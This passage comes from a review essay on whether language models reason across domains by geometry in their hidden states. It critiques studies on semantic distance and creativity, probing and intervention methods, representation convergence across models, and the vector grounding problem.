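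Researchers would then edit the hidden states in two ways. In the first, they would estimate a domain direction from texts that contain no inference, then hold the state at its traffic value along that direction while the model moves on to the artery. In the second, they would leave the state unchanged along the domain direction and replace the relation, such as by exchanging "it accumulates when more enters than leaves" for "it slows down when crowded". They should compare each edit with a random edit of the same size, and use different examples to choose the layers than the ones they report results on.

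If reasoning moves between clusters, blocking the move to the blood cluster should harm inferences from traffic to blood much more than inferences from one road to another. If the model only matches relations, blocking that move should do little harm to either kind of inference, while replacing the relation should change the answers in both. The result could also be mixed, because a model could find the answer by matching relations and still need the blood cluster to express it in words.

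Finding no effect would mean little if the edits covered only one token or layer. Attention can retrieve the original information from other positions, and Nanda and colleagues had to intervene at several layers before their Othello network changed its moves. The edits would therefore have to cover every position that contains the relevant information, and a separate test should confirm that they removed it.

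## Whether distance between domains predicts originality or failure

Semantic distance measures how far apart two domains are by comparing embeddings of texts from each. Traffic, for example, is further from blood flow than from railways. One prediction is that connecting more distant domains produces more original ideas, since fewer people will have made the connection. Another is that greater distance makes the reasoning harder, since less of what holds in one domain carries over to the other. Both could be true, but testing the first requires ratings of ideas, while testing the second requires questions with known answers.

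### From texts to a distance between domains

Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *XDomainBench*, use the simplest method. They embed all the questions they have collected for a domain, average the embeddings, and take the cosine distance between two averages:

distance(A, B) = 1 − cosine(average of A, average of B)

Averaging a domain's texts discards how they are spread out. Suppose half the texts in one domain are at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), while every text in another domain is at (0.71, 0.71). Both averages point the same way, so the distance between the domains is 0, although every text in the first is 0.29 away from every text in the second. Conversely, medicine and physics may have distant averages even if a paper on blood flow is very close to a paper on flow in pipes, and a useful analogy would need those two papers.

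Averaging also makes domains look closer than their individual texts are. Suppose that 20% of each embedding's squared length comes from a part that all texts share, 20% from the domain and 60% from the individual text, with all these parts at right angles to one another. Two texts from different domains then have a cosine of 0.2. When each domain's texts are averaged, the individual parts almost cancel out, leaving the shared and domain parts in equal shares, so the two averages have a cosine of about 0.5.

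The measured distance between domains also depends on the choice of texts. Most of Gong and colleagues' questions on finance, history and sociology come from one trivia dataset, so these domains may look close partly because their questions have the same style. Gong and colleagues remove generic words before embedding the questions, which probably reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it.

### Backpacks inspired by cacti

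Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) tested originality most directly in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*. They asked 140 people and seven language models to invent features for everyday products. In the cross-domain condition, participants received a random source of inspiration for each product, such as a cactus for a backpack, and were asked to turn a property of the source into a feature of the product. In the other condition, participants received no source and were asked to identify and address an unmet user need.

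The researchers drew 100 product–source pairs from ten products and 26 sources, and seven people worked on each pair. Half of the 2,800 ideas came from people and half from models. The model o3 rewrote every idea as a short description that didn't mention the source, so that style wouldn't reveal who had written it. About 1,000 other people then rated the ideas from 1 to 5, with about ten raters per idea.

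A random source raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93 but didn't help the models overall. The effect was 0.48 higher for people than for models, which implies that the models' ratings were about 0.12 lower with a source than without one. The models' ideas were still more original on average than people's in both conditions. With a source, o3 scored 3.83 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 3.76.

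To measure distance, Liu and colleagues embedded up to 50 sentences from the Wikipedia article on each concept. They compared each sentence with a set of reference points spread evenly in all directions, giving more weight to nearer points. This gives each concept a profile of weights, and the distance between two concepts is the difference between their profiles. With the formula as printed, a profile probably captures little of the spread among a concept's sentence embeddings, though in principle it can capture spread that an average leaves out. The embeddings have 768 dimensions, so nearly all cosines with the reference points are close to zero and the weights are almost equal. The small differences between weights depend almost entirely on the average embedding.

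More distant pairs led to more original ideas, with a coefficient of 0.10 for people and 0.18 for models. If these coefficients are standardised, as the notation suggests, distance accounts for about 1% of the variation in originality among people's ideas and 3% among the models'. The gain from having a source also grew as the researchers left out the closer pairs. For o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, the two models with the highest ratings, it was:

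| Pairs included | Gain in originality | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Most distant half | 0.12 | 0.029 |
| Most distant tenth | 0.24 | 0.024 |

The last row seems to rest on only about 20 ideas, one from each of the two models for each of ten pairs. Liu and colleagues also chose these models partly because their cross-domain ideas had scored so well, which biases the result towards a benefit. The overall trend across people and all seven models is better evidence.

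Distance may not be the cause of that trend, because the kind of source changed with distance. The ten products also served as sources for one another, and pairing sneakers with a sofa produced little more than extra cushioning. A tornado is further from a sneaker than a sofa is, but it also has more unusual properties to borrow. Comparing near and far sources of the same kind, such as animals, would help separate the two explanations.

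### Originality without usefulness

Liu and colleagues defined originality for the raters as how novel or unexpected an idea was, so an idea could score highly without being good. One person, given a pickle as the source, proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. The idea scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for usefulness. Across all the ideas, originality correlated at −0.74 with feasibility and −0.08 with usefulness. Willingness to invest depended much more on usefulness (0.71) than on originality (0.23).

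People and models differed most clearly in the most original tenth of cross-domain ideas, where people's ideas were as original as the models' but scored 0.81 points lower on usefulness. Liu and colleagues suggest that people tended to borrow a source's appearance, while models borrowed how it works. When the task was to redesign a car using ideas from a pickle, many people suggested bumpy green paint, whereas one model idea used tiny capsules of brine to seal scratches.

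The first author scored all 1,400 cross-domain ideas from 1 for pure appearance to 5 for pure structure. Among people's ideas, each extra point was associated with 0.21 more usefulness but only 0.06 more originality. A second, independent coder would make the scores more convincing. Still, they fit the account of analogy as matching relations, since a useful idea seems to need a relation that works in both domains, however far apart they are.

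In the Divergent Association Task, participants list ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, without having to produce an idea. The score is 100 times the average cosine distance between the words, usually for seven of the ten. If all the word vectors were at right angles, the score would be 100. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues as evidence that models can match or outperform people, although the most creative people still do better.

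A program that picks nouns at random from a dictionary would also do well on this task, because unrelated words have low cosines. The test may still be informative for people, who find it hard to stop one word from suggesting the next. Those who manage it may be more creative in other ways. A model may not have this difficulty, so a high score is much weaker evidence that it is creative.

### More domains or more distance?

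Gong and colleagues studied difficulty instead, using conversations in which later questions build on earlier ones. Their benchmark has 8,598 conversations covering 20 single domains, 24 pairs, 10 sets of three and 8 sets of four. They tested 14 models, with these average results:

| Number of domains | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the expected answer's words in the model's answer (recall) | 31.3% | 28.0% | 24.1% | 21.9% |
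| Answers that language-model judges accepted | 37.1% | 33.0% | 29.0% | 26.8% |
| Conversations with an average recall of at least 50% | 40.2% | 29.4% | 28.1% | 29.3% |

Gong and colleagues call this a reasoning collapse that accelerates as the number of domains grows. These average scores do fall, but the decline doesn't accelerate. Adding a fourth domain lowers recall less than adding the second or third, and nearly all of the drop in successful conversations comes when the second domain is added.

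The benchmark can't show whether distance causes failures, because Gong and colleagues deliberately combined domains that were close together. For pairs, they considered each domain's five nearest neighbours and required a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. They built larger sets by adding whichever domain kept the average distance lowest, then checked that the combinations made sense. They report no results by distance. The number of domains is also partly related to distance, since four neighbouring domains will usually be further apart on average than the closest two of them.

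Results for individual pairs are at most weak evidence that distance predicts failure. Gong and colleagues compared recall on the first question of each conversation with recall on the single-domain questions used to build it. Recall fell by an average of 3.3 percentage points for pairs of domains, 5.9 for sets of three and 5.1 for sets of four. The 14.5-point rise for biology with medicine and the 12.3-point fall for biology with physics would be consistent with an effect of distance, but recall also fell by 9.9 points for art with music, which most people would consider close. Gong and colleagues have already calculated the distances between all 20 domains, so they could check whether recall falls more as distance increases. A proper test would also include distant pairs.

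The scores may have fallen for other reasons. The single-domain questions come mostly from public datasets that the models may have seen in training, whereas a language model wrote the combined questions for this benchmark. The scoring also looks doubtful. On multiple-choice questions about four domains, the models averaged 15.2%, although guessing among four options would give 25%. In mathematics alone, average recall was 6.9%, even though the question pool is mostly grade-school problems that even small models usually solve. Some of the measured failures therefore probably come from answer formats or faulty reference answers. The newest model tested was GPT-5.2, from 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

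### Cosmology as a test of closeness

Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026), in *Discovery by Dreaming*, claim that combining knowledge from different domains leads to discoveries, while rehearsing knowledge from one domain does not. They compare this combining to how dreams mix unrelated memories. One of their two systems stores short claims from scientific papers and uses a language model to look for mechanisms shared by claims from different fields. For example, a drug's binding to its target and a change of state in a material may both depend on many parts acting together once they reach a threshold.

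As a contrasting case, Zahn and colleagues collected 4,797 claims from 3,532 cosmology papers in 12 subfields. Combining claims across subfields did only 0.04 better than combining them at random. They attribute this to the subfields sharing so much theory and method that they aren't really distinct domains, and conclude that the benefit grows with the distance between domains.

This comparison would probably show little difference at any distance. If random combination draws on the whole collection and the subfields are equally large, 11 out of 12 random pairs already come from different subfields, so the two conditions are nearly the same. Zahn and colleagues also judged by inspection that the subfields were close and did not measure the distance between them. There is no comparable score for distant fields, because they withdrew their earlier success rates after finding that the judging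 model accepted nearly every connection, within and between domains.

They still report a correlation of 0.54 between how far apart two fields are and the rank of the connections found between them, based on 32 cases. They also note that the claims their system connects across fields are further apart than pairs within one field. But this would be true of almost any pair of claims from different fields, including useless pairs.

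Another of their results suggests the opposite. They took 1,319 pairs of recent papers from different fields in which one paper cites the other, and compared them with random pairs from different fields. The citing pairs were at about the 95th percentile for similarity, so the connections scientists make seem to join papers that are unusually close for papers from different fields. The citation itself may explain part of this closeness, since a paper tends to share vocabulary with the work it cites. Still, we would expect this result if fields that are far apart on average contain a few papers that are close to each other.

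In their second system, Zahn and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on extra material that links domains. This raised its score on held-out tasks by 5.64 percentage points, compared with 1.74 when they paired the material at random. However, the gain vanished when they doubled the training length, and in Mistral-7B the method lowered scores in all nine tests. The largest gain was in a category that is supposed to require transfer between domains, but in the example they print from it, the user only says "hi" and the model offers to help. An earlier finding was that the gain increases with the distance between domains, but they now treat this as a hypothesis.

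### Whether models can leave familiar regions

A more basic dispute is whether models can make distant connections at all. The geometric argument that they can't is that a model learns its space from existing text, so it can reach only the regions and follow only the connections that people have already written about. *LLM Daydreaming*, a 2025 essay by the writer Gwern, makes a related argument without the geometry. It suggests that models are "trapped in their prior knowledge" because their weights stay fixed after training, and that they lack the background thinking that gives people sudden insights.

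An idea that joins two familiar concepts can be new, so the geometric argument doesn't show that a model with only familiar concepts is limited to familiar ideas. A model with a fixed set of 10,000 concepts can form almost 50 million pairs, and the concepts in most of those pairs have probably never appeared together in any text. The difficulty is finding the few pairs worth joining.

Gwern's proposal is to search for them in the background:

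1. Draw two items at random from a store of facts.
2. Have a language model look for a connection that isn't obvious.
3. Have a second model, the critic, score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Add the best results to the store, so that later searches can combine them with everything else.

Gwern guesses that this could cost up to about 20 times as much as ordinary use, because almost all pairs produce nothing useful. Searching only related topics might save money, but he suspects that the most distant pairs may be the important ones. He gives no experimental evidence for this. The citation result from Zahn and colleagues suggests a cheaper search that starts with unusually similar papers from different fields, although this search could miss connections that nobody has noticed yet.

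The critic would have to be extremely selective. Zahn and colleagues tested a judging model on connections between randomly re-paired domains, and under a lenient standard it accepted 1 of 14, or about 7%. If one pair in 10,000 is valuable and the critic accepts 7% of the rest, it will accept about 700 bad ideas for every good one. Under a stricter standard, the model accepted none of the 14, but it also rejected 29% of the connections between the original domains. Fourteen cases are far too few to show that the error rate is as low as this search would need.

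Liu and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that models are confined to familiar ideas, because raters judged the models' ideas more original than people's even when no source was supplied. The researchers suggest that models reach remote concepts on their own because they learn from so much text, which would leave less for a supplied source to add. But the raters judged ideas one at a time, so a model could score well with an idea that it gives to everyone who asks. The study also examined only finished ideas, and the researchers say other methods would be needed to find out how the models produced them.

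Gwern's essay assumes that no language model has yet made a breakthrough. That view was common in 2025 but is hard to maintain in late 2026, since AI developers have reported new mathematical results from their models, some with computer-checked proofs. These results count against the claim that models can only repeat what is known. They don't settle whether distance between domains helps, because a new proof may draw on only one field. To find out, researchers would have to record which fields each attempt drew on and compare the distances between fields in successful and failed attempts.

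## Whether the geometry takes part in the computation

A pattern in a model's hidden states may help produce the model's answers, or it may be a by-product of training that later layers don't use. Researchers often go straight from finding a pattern to using it to explain the model's behaviour. That step treats four claims as one, though each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The structure is present | Measure it in the full space, not on a two-dimensional map |
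| It encodes a property that a probe can decode | Train a probe and check whether it identifies the property in new examples |
| The model uses it | Change the representation and check whether the output changes as predicted |
| It is enough to explain the behaviour | Predict the model's output on new inputs, including its mistakes, from the structure alone |

A structure can be present without encoding anything. Golechha and colleagues found simplices for nonsense categories, but a probe trained on "piano" and "Thursday" has no basis for classifying "gravel" as a third member of the same made-up category.

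A probe can also decode a property that the model doesn't use. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) studied small networks that process lists of zeros and ones. Before training, a probe could read one entry of the list from a network's last hidden layer with at least 98% accuracy. The weights were still random, so the network can't have been using that entry for a task.

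A probe with perfect accuracy may be detecting a different property from the one it was meant to find. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode in Language Model Hidden States*, trained probes to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in Qwen3-14B. The probes were 100% accurate at layer 32 of 40, but each type of reasoning came from a different benchmark, and they found that differences in format between the benchmarks accounted for the whole separation.

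### Simple features take up more of the space

The main experiment by Lampinen, Chan and Hermann shows how a direction can pass the third test and fail the fourth. They trained a network to compute two properties of a list of 32 entries. The easy property was the value of one entry, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other entries was odd. The trained network computed both perfectly for new lists, using the same kind of simple classifier on its last hidden layer for each.

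The researchers then changed that layer along the direction for one property at a time. Changes along the easy direction could flip every easy answer without affecting any hard ones. The same was true of the hard direction and the hard answers, unless the change was extremely large. The network therefore uses the easy direction, but an account based only on this direction would not explain half of the output.

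*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy property explained more than 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard property explained only about 5%. On a plot of the first two principal components, the points form two clean clusters that match the easy property, and the hard property is almost invisible. Someone could easily settle for an account that leaves out the hard property.

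Cosine similarity has the same problem here as it did when it scored two opposite reviews of one camera as more similar than two favourable texts. Grouping the lists by cosine similarity would mostly sort them by the easy property and suggest that the network does not use the hard one, even though the network always gets the hard one right.

Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Representational similarity analysis measures how similar each pair of inputs is within each network, then compares those similarities across networks. By this measure, a network trained on both an easy and a hard property looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and very different from those trained only on the hard one. In another comparison, networks trained on the same hard tasks looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier tasks.

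Part of the bias comes from the order of learning. The network learns the easy property first, and the gap narrowed when Lampinen, Chan and Hermann taught it the hard one first. The rest arises because a network can compute a hard property in several ways. For example, it can compute "exactly one of X and Y" as "X or Y, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X". These calculations leave different patterns in the hidden layer, and a measure based only on the final answer can miss them. The gap disappeared when the researchers taught the hard property first and also counted every pattern formed by its inputs.

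Frequency mattered as well as difficulty, since rare properties took up less variance than common ones even when the network had learned both perfectly. The bias towards easier properties was reversed in some image networks, which represented shape more strongly than colour although colour was easier to learn.

These networks are tiny compared with a language model, but the result is relevant to reasoning across domains. A text's topic is probably easier to compute than the relation its argument depends on, so topic could dominate the clusters and distances even if the model relied just as much on the relation.

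In an extreme case, a system can use information that no ordinary probe would find. Lampinen and colleagues give the example of homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers. A toy version multiplies each number by 37 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101, so 3 becomes 10, 5 becomes 84 and 8 becomes 94. Since 10 + 84 = 94, a machine can add 3 and 5 correctly using only the codes. Unlike this toy code, real schemes are hard to break, and they allow any algebraic calculation. They are also slow, so a trained network is unlikely to work this way. Still, the example shows that a failed probe can't prove that a model lacks a piece of information or doesn't use it.

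### Identical outputs from different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network receives the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every possible input. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained the second with ordinary gradient descent, starting from random weights, until it reproduced the picture.

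In the Picbreeder network, the left–right symmetry of the skull appears in early layers, and different neurons correspond to its outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing a single weight can open the mouth or make the skull wink. In the second network, the two halves become symmetric only at the output, and changing a single weight distorts the image in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call its representation "fractured" because it splits one concept into separate pieces, and "entangled" because pieces that should be independent affect one another.

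The researchers tested whether the second network looked disordered only because they had inspected single neurons. If so, rotating the coordinates would reveal cleaner features. They examined the principal components and changed the weights in random directions. The Picbreeder network's skull still varied in sensible ways, while the second network's skull still lost its shape.

The comparison favours Picbreeder in one respect, because its users kept choosing among variations of earlier pictures. Networks that varied in interesting ways were therefore more likely to have descendants. Gradient descent put no such pressure on the second network. The experiment shows that networks with very different internals can behave identically, but it doesn't show how often large models are fractured.

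For language models, the evidence is indirect. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 each time. They conclude that it used different algorithms for different objects. However, a single addition algorithm could also produce this error if the surrounding words interfered with its input. Kumar and colleagues also say that newer models may no longer make such mistakes even if the underlying fracture remains, which makes the hypothesis hard to test by behaviour alone.

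Representations may also be more fractured for some topics than for others. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026), a follow-up to this work, takes the curves for counting, weekdays and colours as a sign that language models have learned good representations of those topics. It also reports experiments in which the regularity of a representation affected learning and generalisation. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the broader difficulty that two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still respond differently to an intervention.

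### How interventions can mislead

An intervention changes the representation while the text stays the same, so any change in the output must come from the edit. Editing the weekday circle and patching hidden states in analogies therefore give better evidence that the model uses the geometry than any probe does. But an edit may change the output through a mechanism that the model never uses without it.

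Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is 0 for all real text, but later layers would produce praise if it were positive. A researcher tests the direction (1, 1), scoring each state by the sum of its coordinates. Positive reviews, at (1, 0), score 1 and negative ones, at (−1, 0), score −1, so the direction works perfectly as a probe.

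The researcher now moves a negative review along (1, 1) until it has the score of a positive one. It lands at (0, 1), and the model writes praise. The direction has passed both the decoding test and the intervention test, yet on real text the model uses neither coordinate to tell the reviews apart. The edit worked by activating a normally dormant pathway. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in 2023. No real text produces a state like (0, 1), which is one warning sign, so researchers should check how far their edited states are from natural ones.

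Strong edits can also hide other causes. Suppose a model adds two signals, each between −1 and 1, and answers "yes" if the sum is positive. Setting the first signal to 5 produces "yes" whatever the second one is, so the first seems to decide the answer alone. Lampinen and colleagues call this causal preemption. Removing a signal can instead hide its own contribution. If both signals are 1, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, so each appears unnecessary.

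Side effects are easier to detect, but researchers have to look for them. A large vector can change the output's topic, language or fluency along with the intended property. Random vectors of the same size provide a baseline, as in Kharlapenko and colleagues' block puzzles.

These checks don't reveal features that the researcher never thought to edit. Researchers usually choose their targets with principal components, clustering or regression, which favour features with high variance. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full description of the system's behaviour and looking for the parts that the known features don't explain. This is practical for a network with two outputs but much harder for a language model.

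### Inferring a hidden rule

Instead of editing hidden states, researchers can train a model towards a particular geometry and see whether its behaviour improves. Zeng and Wang (2026) did this with a guessing game in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. In each round, the model receives one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", and answers "left" or "right". It learns the correct answers from feedback, but occasionally all four answers switch without warning.

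The answers for "baf" and "teq" switch together, so a model that has learned the hidden rule needs only one mistake to adjust, while a model that has only memorised the pairs must relearn each word. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if, after its first opportunity to notice a switch, the model got the next new word right significantly more often than chance. Across 11 Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, 16.2% of sessions met this criterion.

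The geometry they looked for is a parallelogram. Suppose the switch moves "baf" from (0, 0) to (0, 1) and "teq" from (1, 0) to (1, 1). Both words move by (0, 1), so a boundary learned from "baf" also works for "teq". If "teq" moved to (1, −1) instead, the same boundary would misclassify its new position.

| Measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding the word | 0.994 | 0.992 |
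| Decoding which rule applies | 0.788 | 0.862 |
| Decoding the rule for words not used to train the probe | 0.754 | 0.850 |
| Average cosine between the steps for different words | 0.407 | 0.495 |

A probe could decode the word almost perfectly in both successful and unsuccessful sessions, so its accuracy didn't predict whether the model would infer the rule. The representation of the rule differed between the two groups, but some of this difference may come from model size. The comparison pools sessions from all the models, and larger models passed more often and had hidden states from which a probe could decode the rule more accurately. Within the successful sessions, however, the geometry was weaker on trials where the model made a mistake, which size can't explain.

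In the training experiment, Zeng and Wang rewarded models only for making the steps between conditions more parallel, not for predicting text. They compared this with ordinary training on sequences from the game and evaluated the models on new words.

| Training | Sessions with inference | Accuracy on the first test of inference after a switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 45% |
| Geometry only | 43.2% | 63% |
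| Predicting answers and rewards in the game | 76.1% | 77% |

Geometric training raised accuracy by 21 percentage points in the higher layers, compared with 5 in the lower layers. Ordinary training also made the steps more parallel, although it did not directly reward this.

These results are stronger evidence than a correlation that the models use the geometry. But to decide which steps should be parallel, Zeng and Wang sorted the trials by the true rule, the correct answer and the size of the reward, so the geometric training also pushed the models to represent the rule and the answer. That may have helped more than the parallel steps did. Zeng and Wang don't describe repeating the training with shuffled labels, which would show whether the labels matter, or teaching the same labels without requiring parallel steps, which would be an even better test of the geometry.

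### Whether different models share a geometry

If geometry is part of how models work in general, different models should have similar geometry. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models improve, their representations converge on a shared model of the reality behind their data, even if one model learns from text and another from images. This strong form of the claim is called the Platonic representation hypothesis.

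Jha and colleagues (2025) translated vectors between the spaces of different embedding models without learning from any matched pairs. This can work only if the two clouds of points have similar shapes, much as one can align two maps of the same coast without place names. They studied embedding models, not the hidden states of models that generate text.

Measuring convergence requires a careful baseline. A common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities between all pairs of points in one model with those in another. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either space leaves the score unchanged, and 1 is perfect agreement. But in its simplest version, two unrelated sets of n random points in d dimensions score about

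d / (n + d)

With 1,000 texts, the similarity score between two unrelated sets of random points is 0.34 in 512 dimensions and 0.80 in 4,096. Larger models usually have wider hidden states, so they could appear to converge even if their representations had nothing in common. Real hidden states fill fewer dimensions than random points, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić raised this problem in their 2026 reanalysis, which they call an "Aristotelian view". They compared each score with scores for randomly permuted data. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall geometry disappeared, but points still had similar close neighbours across models. This fits Khatir and colleagues' finding that a token's nearest neighbours matched much better across two sizes of Llama-3 than its wider neighbourhood did.

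Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, found broader agreement among language models. They compared 23 base models from six families, using random permutations and a version of CKA that corrects for small samples. CKA stayed above 0.7 at matching depths for most of the pairs they show. Agreement was much lower when they scrambled the contexts or compared language models with older word vectors, so word co-occurrence alone doesn't explain the agreement among language models.

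Hu and colleagues also studied how context moves a word's hidden state, using a neutral prompt and prompts about, for example, a concept's sensory properties or a typical situation. The hidden states of different words moved in different directions, and the main direction accounted for only 7 to 15% of the variance. But words that moved similarly in one model tended to do so in another. If "doctor" moves like "nurse" in one model, its movement in another should resemble that of "nurse" there. Such predictions, made for held-out words, clearly beat predictions with shuffled weights.

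This agreement shows that the geometry isn't an accident of one training run, but not why the models agree. They learned from similar text, and some aren't independent, since the three Ministral models come from a larger Mistral model that is also in the comparison. Hu and colleagues didn't change any of the shared structure to see whether doing so affects the models' output.

Nor does agreement mean that two models compute the same things. CKA gives a feature weight in proportion to the square of its variance. Suppose two networks share an easy feature with 50% of the variance, but each also computes a different hard feature with 5%. If the rest of the variance is spread so thinly that we can ignore it, their CKA is

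0.50² / (0.50² + 0.05²) = 0.99

The score is almost perfect even though the networks share none of their hard features. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suggest that convergence may reflect only the easiest features. They also mention a more optimistic explanation, that the same problems have few efficient solutions.

Specific shapes transfer less reliably than overall similarity. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for curves like the one that tracks line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found such curves in two Gemma models and one Qwen model when the model could compute a value from the token itself. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. How the models transformed the curves also depended on their architecture.

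Even one model's geometry can change with further training. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) tested whether a direction that separates reasoning tasks from factual recall remains after reinforcement learning. A linear probe could distinguish the tasks before and after the training, but the original direction and the broader geometry didn't persist. A probe or steering vector from one version of a model may therefore need refitting for the next, even if both versions represent the same distinction.

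### What the vectors refer to

All of this evidence concerns relations among vectors and their effects on text. Philosophers have asked whether such relations can make a vector refer to anything in the world. Mollo and Millière named this the vector grounding problem in 2023, after the older question of how symbols in a computer get their meaning. Someone with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could learn how each word relates to the others without knowing what any of them refers to.

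In the circle of weekdays, for example, moving every day one place around leaves all the distances unchanged, but Monday's point now belongs to Tuesday. The distances among the seven points therefore can't determine which one stands for Monday.

Richer relations might remove this ambiguity. If "weekend" lies near Saturday and Sunday, rotating only the days changes their distances from it. With a whole vocabulary, very few rearrangements may preserve all the distances, which would also help explain why Jha and colleagues could match two spaces without paired examples. But they matched vectors with other vectors, and relations between vectors can single out one point without connecting it to an actual day.

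Another reply is that the history of the text supplies the missing connection. People tend to write "it's raining" when it rains, so there is a causal chain from the weather to the model's weights. Mollo and Millière argue that causal connections aren't enough, because the model's states must also have acquired the function of carrying information about the world. They think training can give the states this function, even in a model without a camera or body. For example, rewarding correct answers favours states that track the facts. Critics can respond that such training rewards answers that people accept, which aren't always correct.

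Many geometric explanations hold whether or not a model's vectors refer to things in the world. Rotating a point two places around a circle explains how a model gets from "Monday" to "Wednesday" even if the point doesn't refer to a real day. Reference matters more for the claim that a model reasons about blood and traffic themselves. An intervention can show that a vector makes the model write that an artery wall stretches, but not whether the vector refers to arteries or only helps the model use the word "artery".
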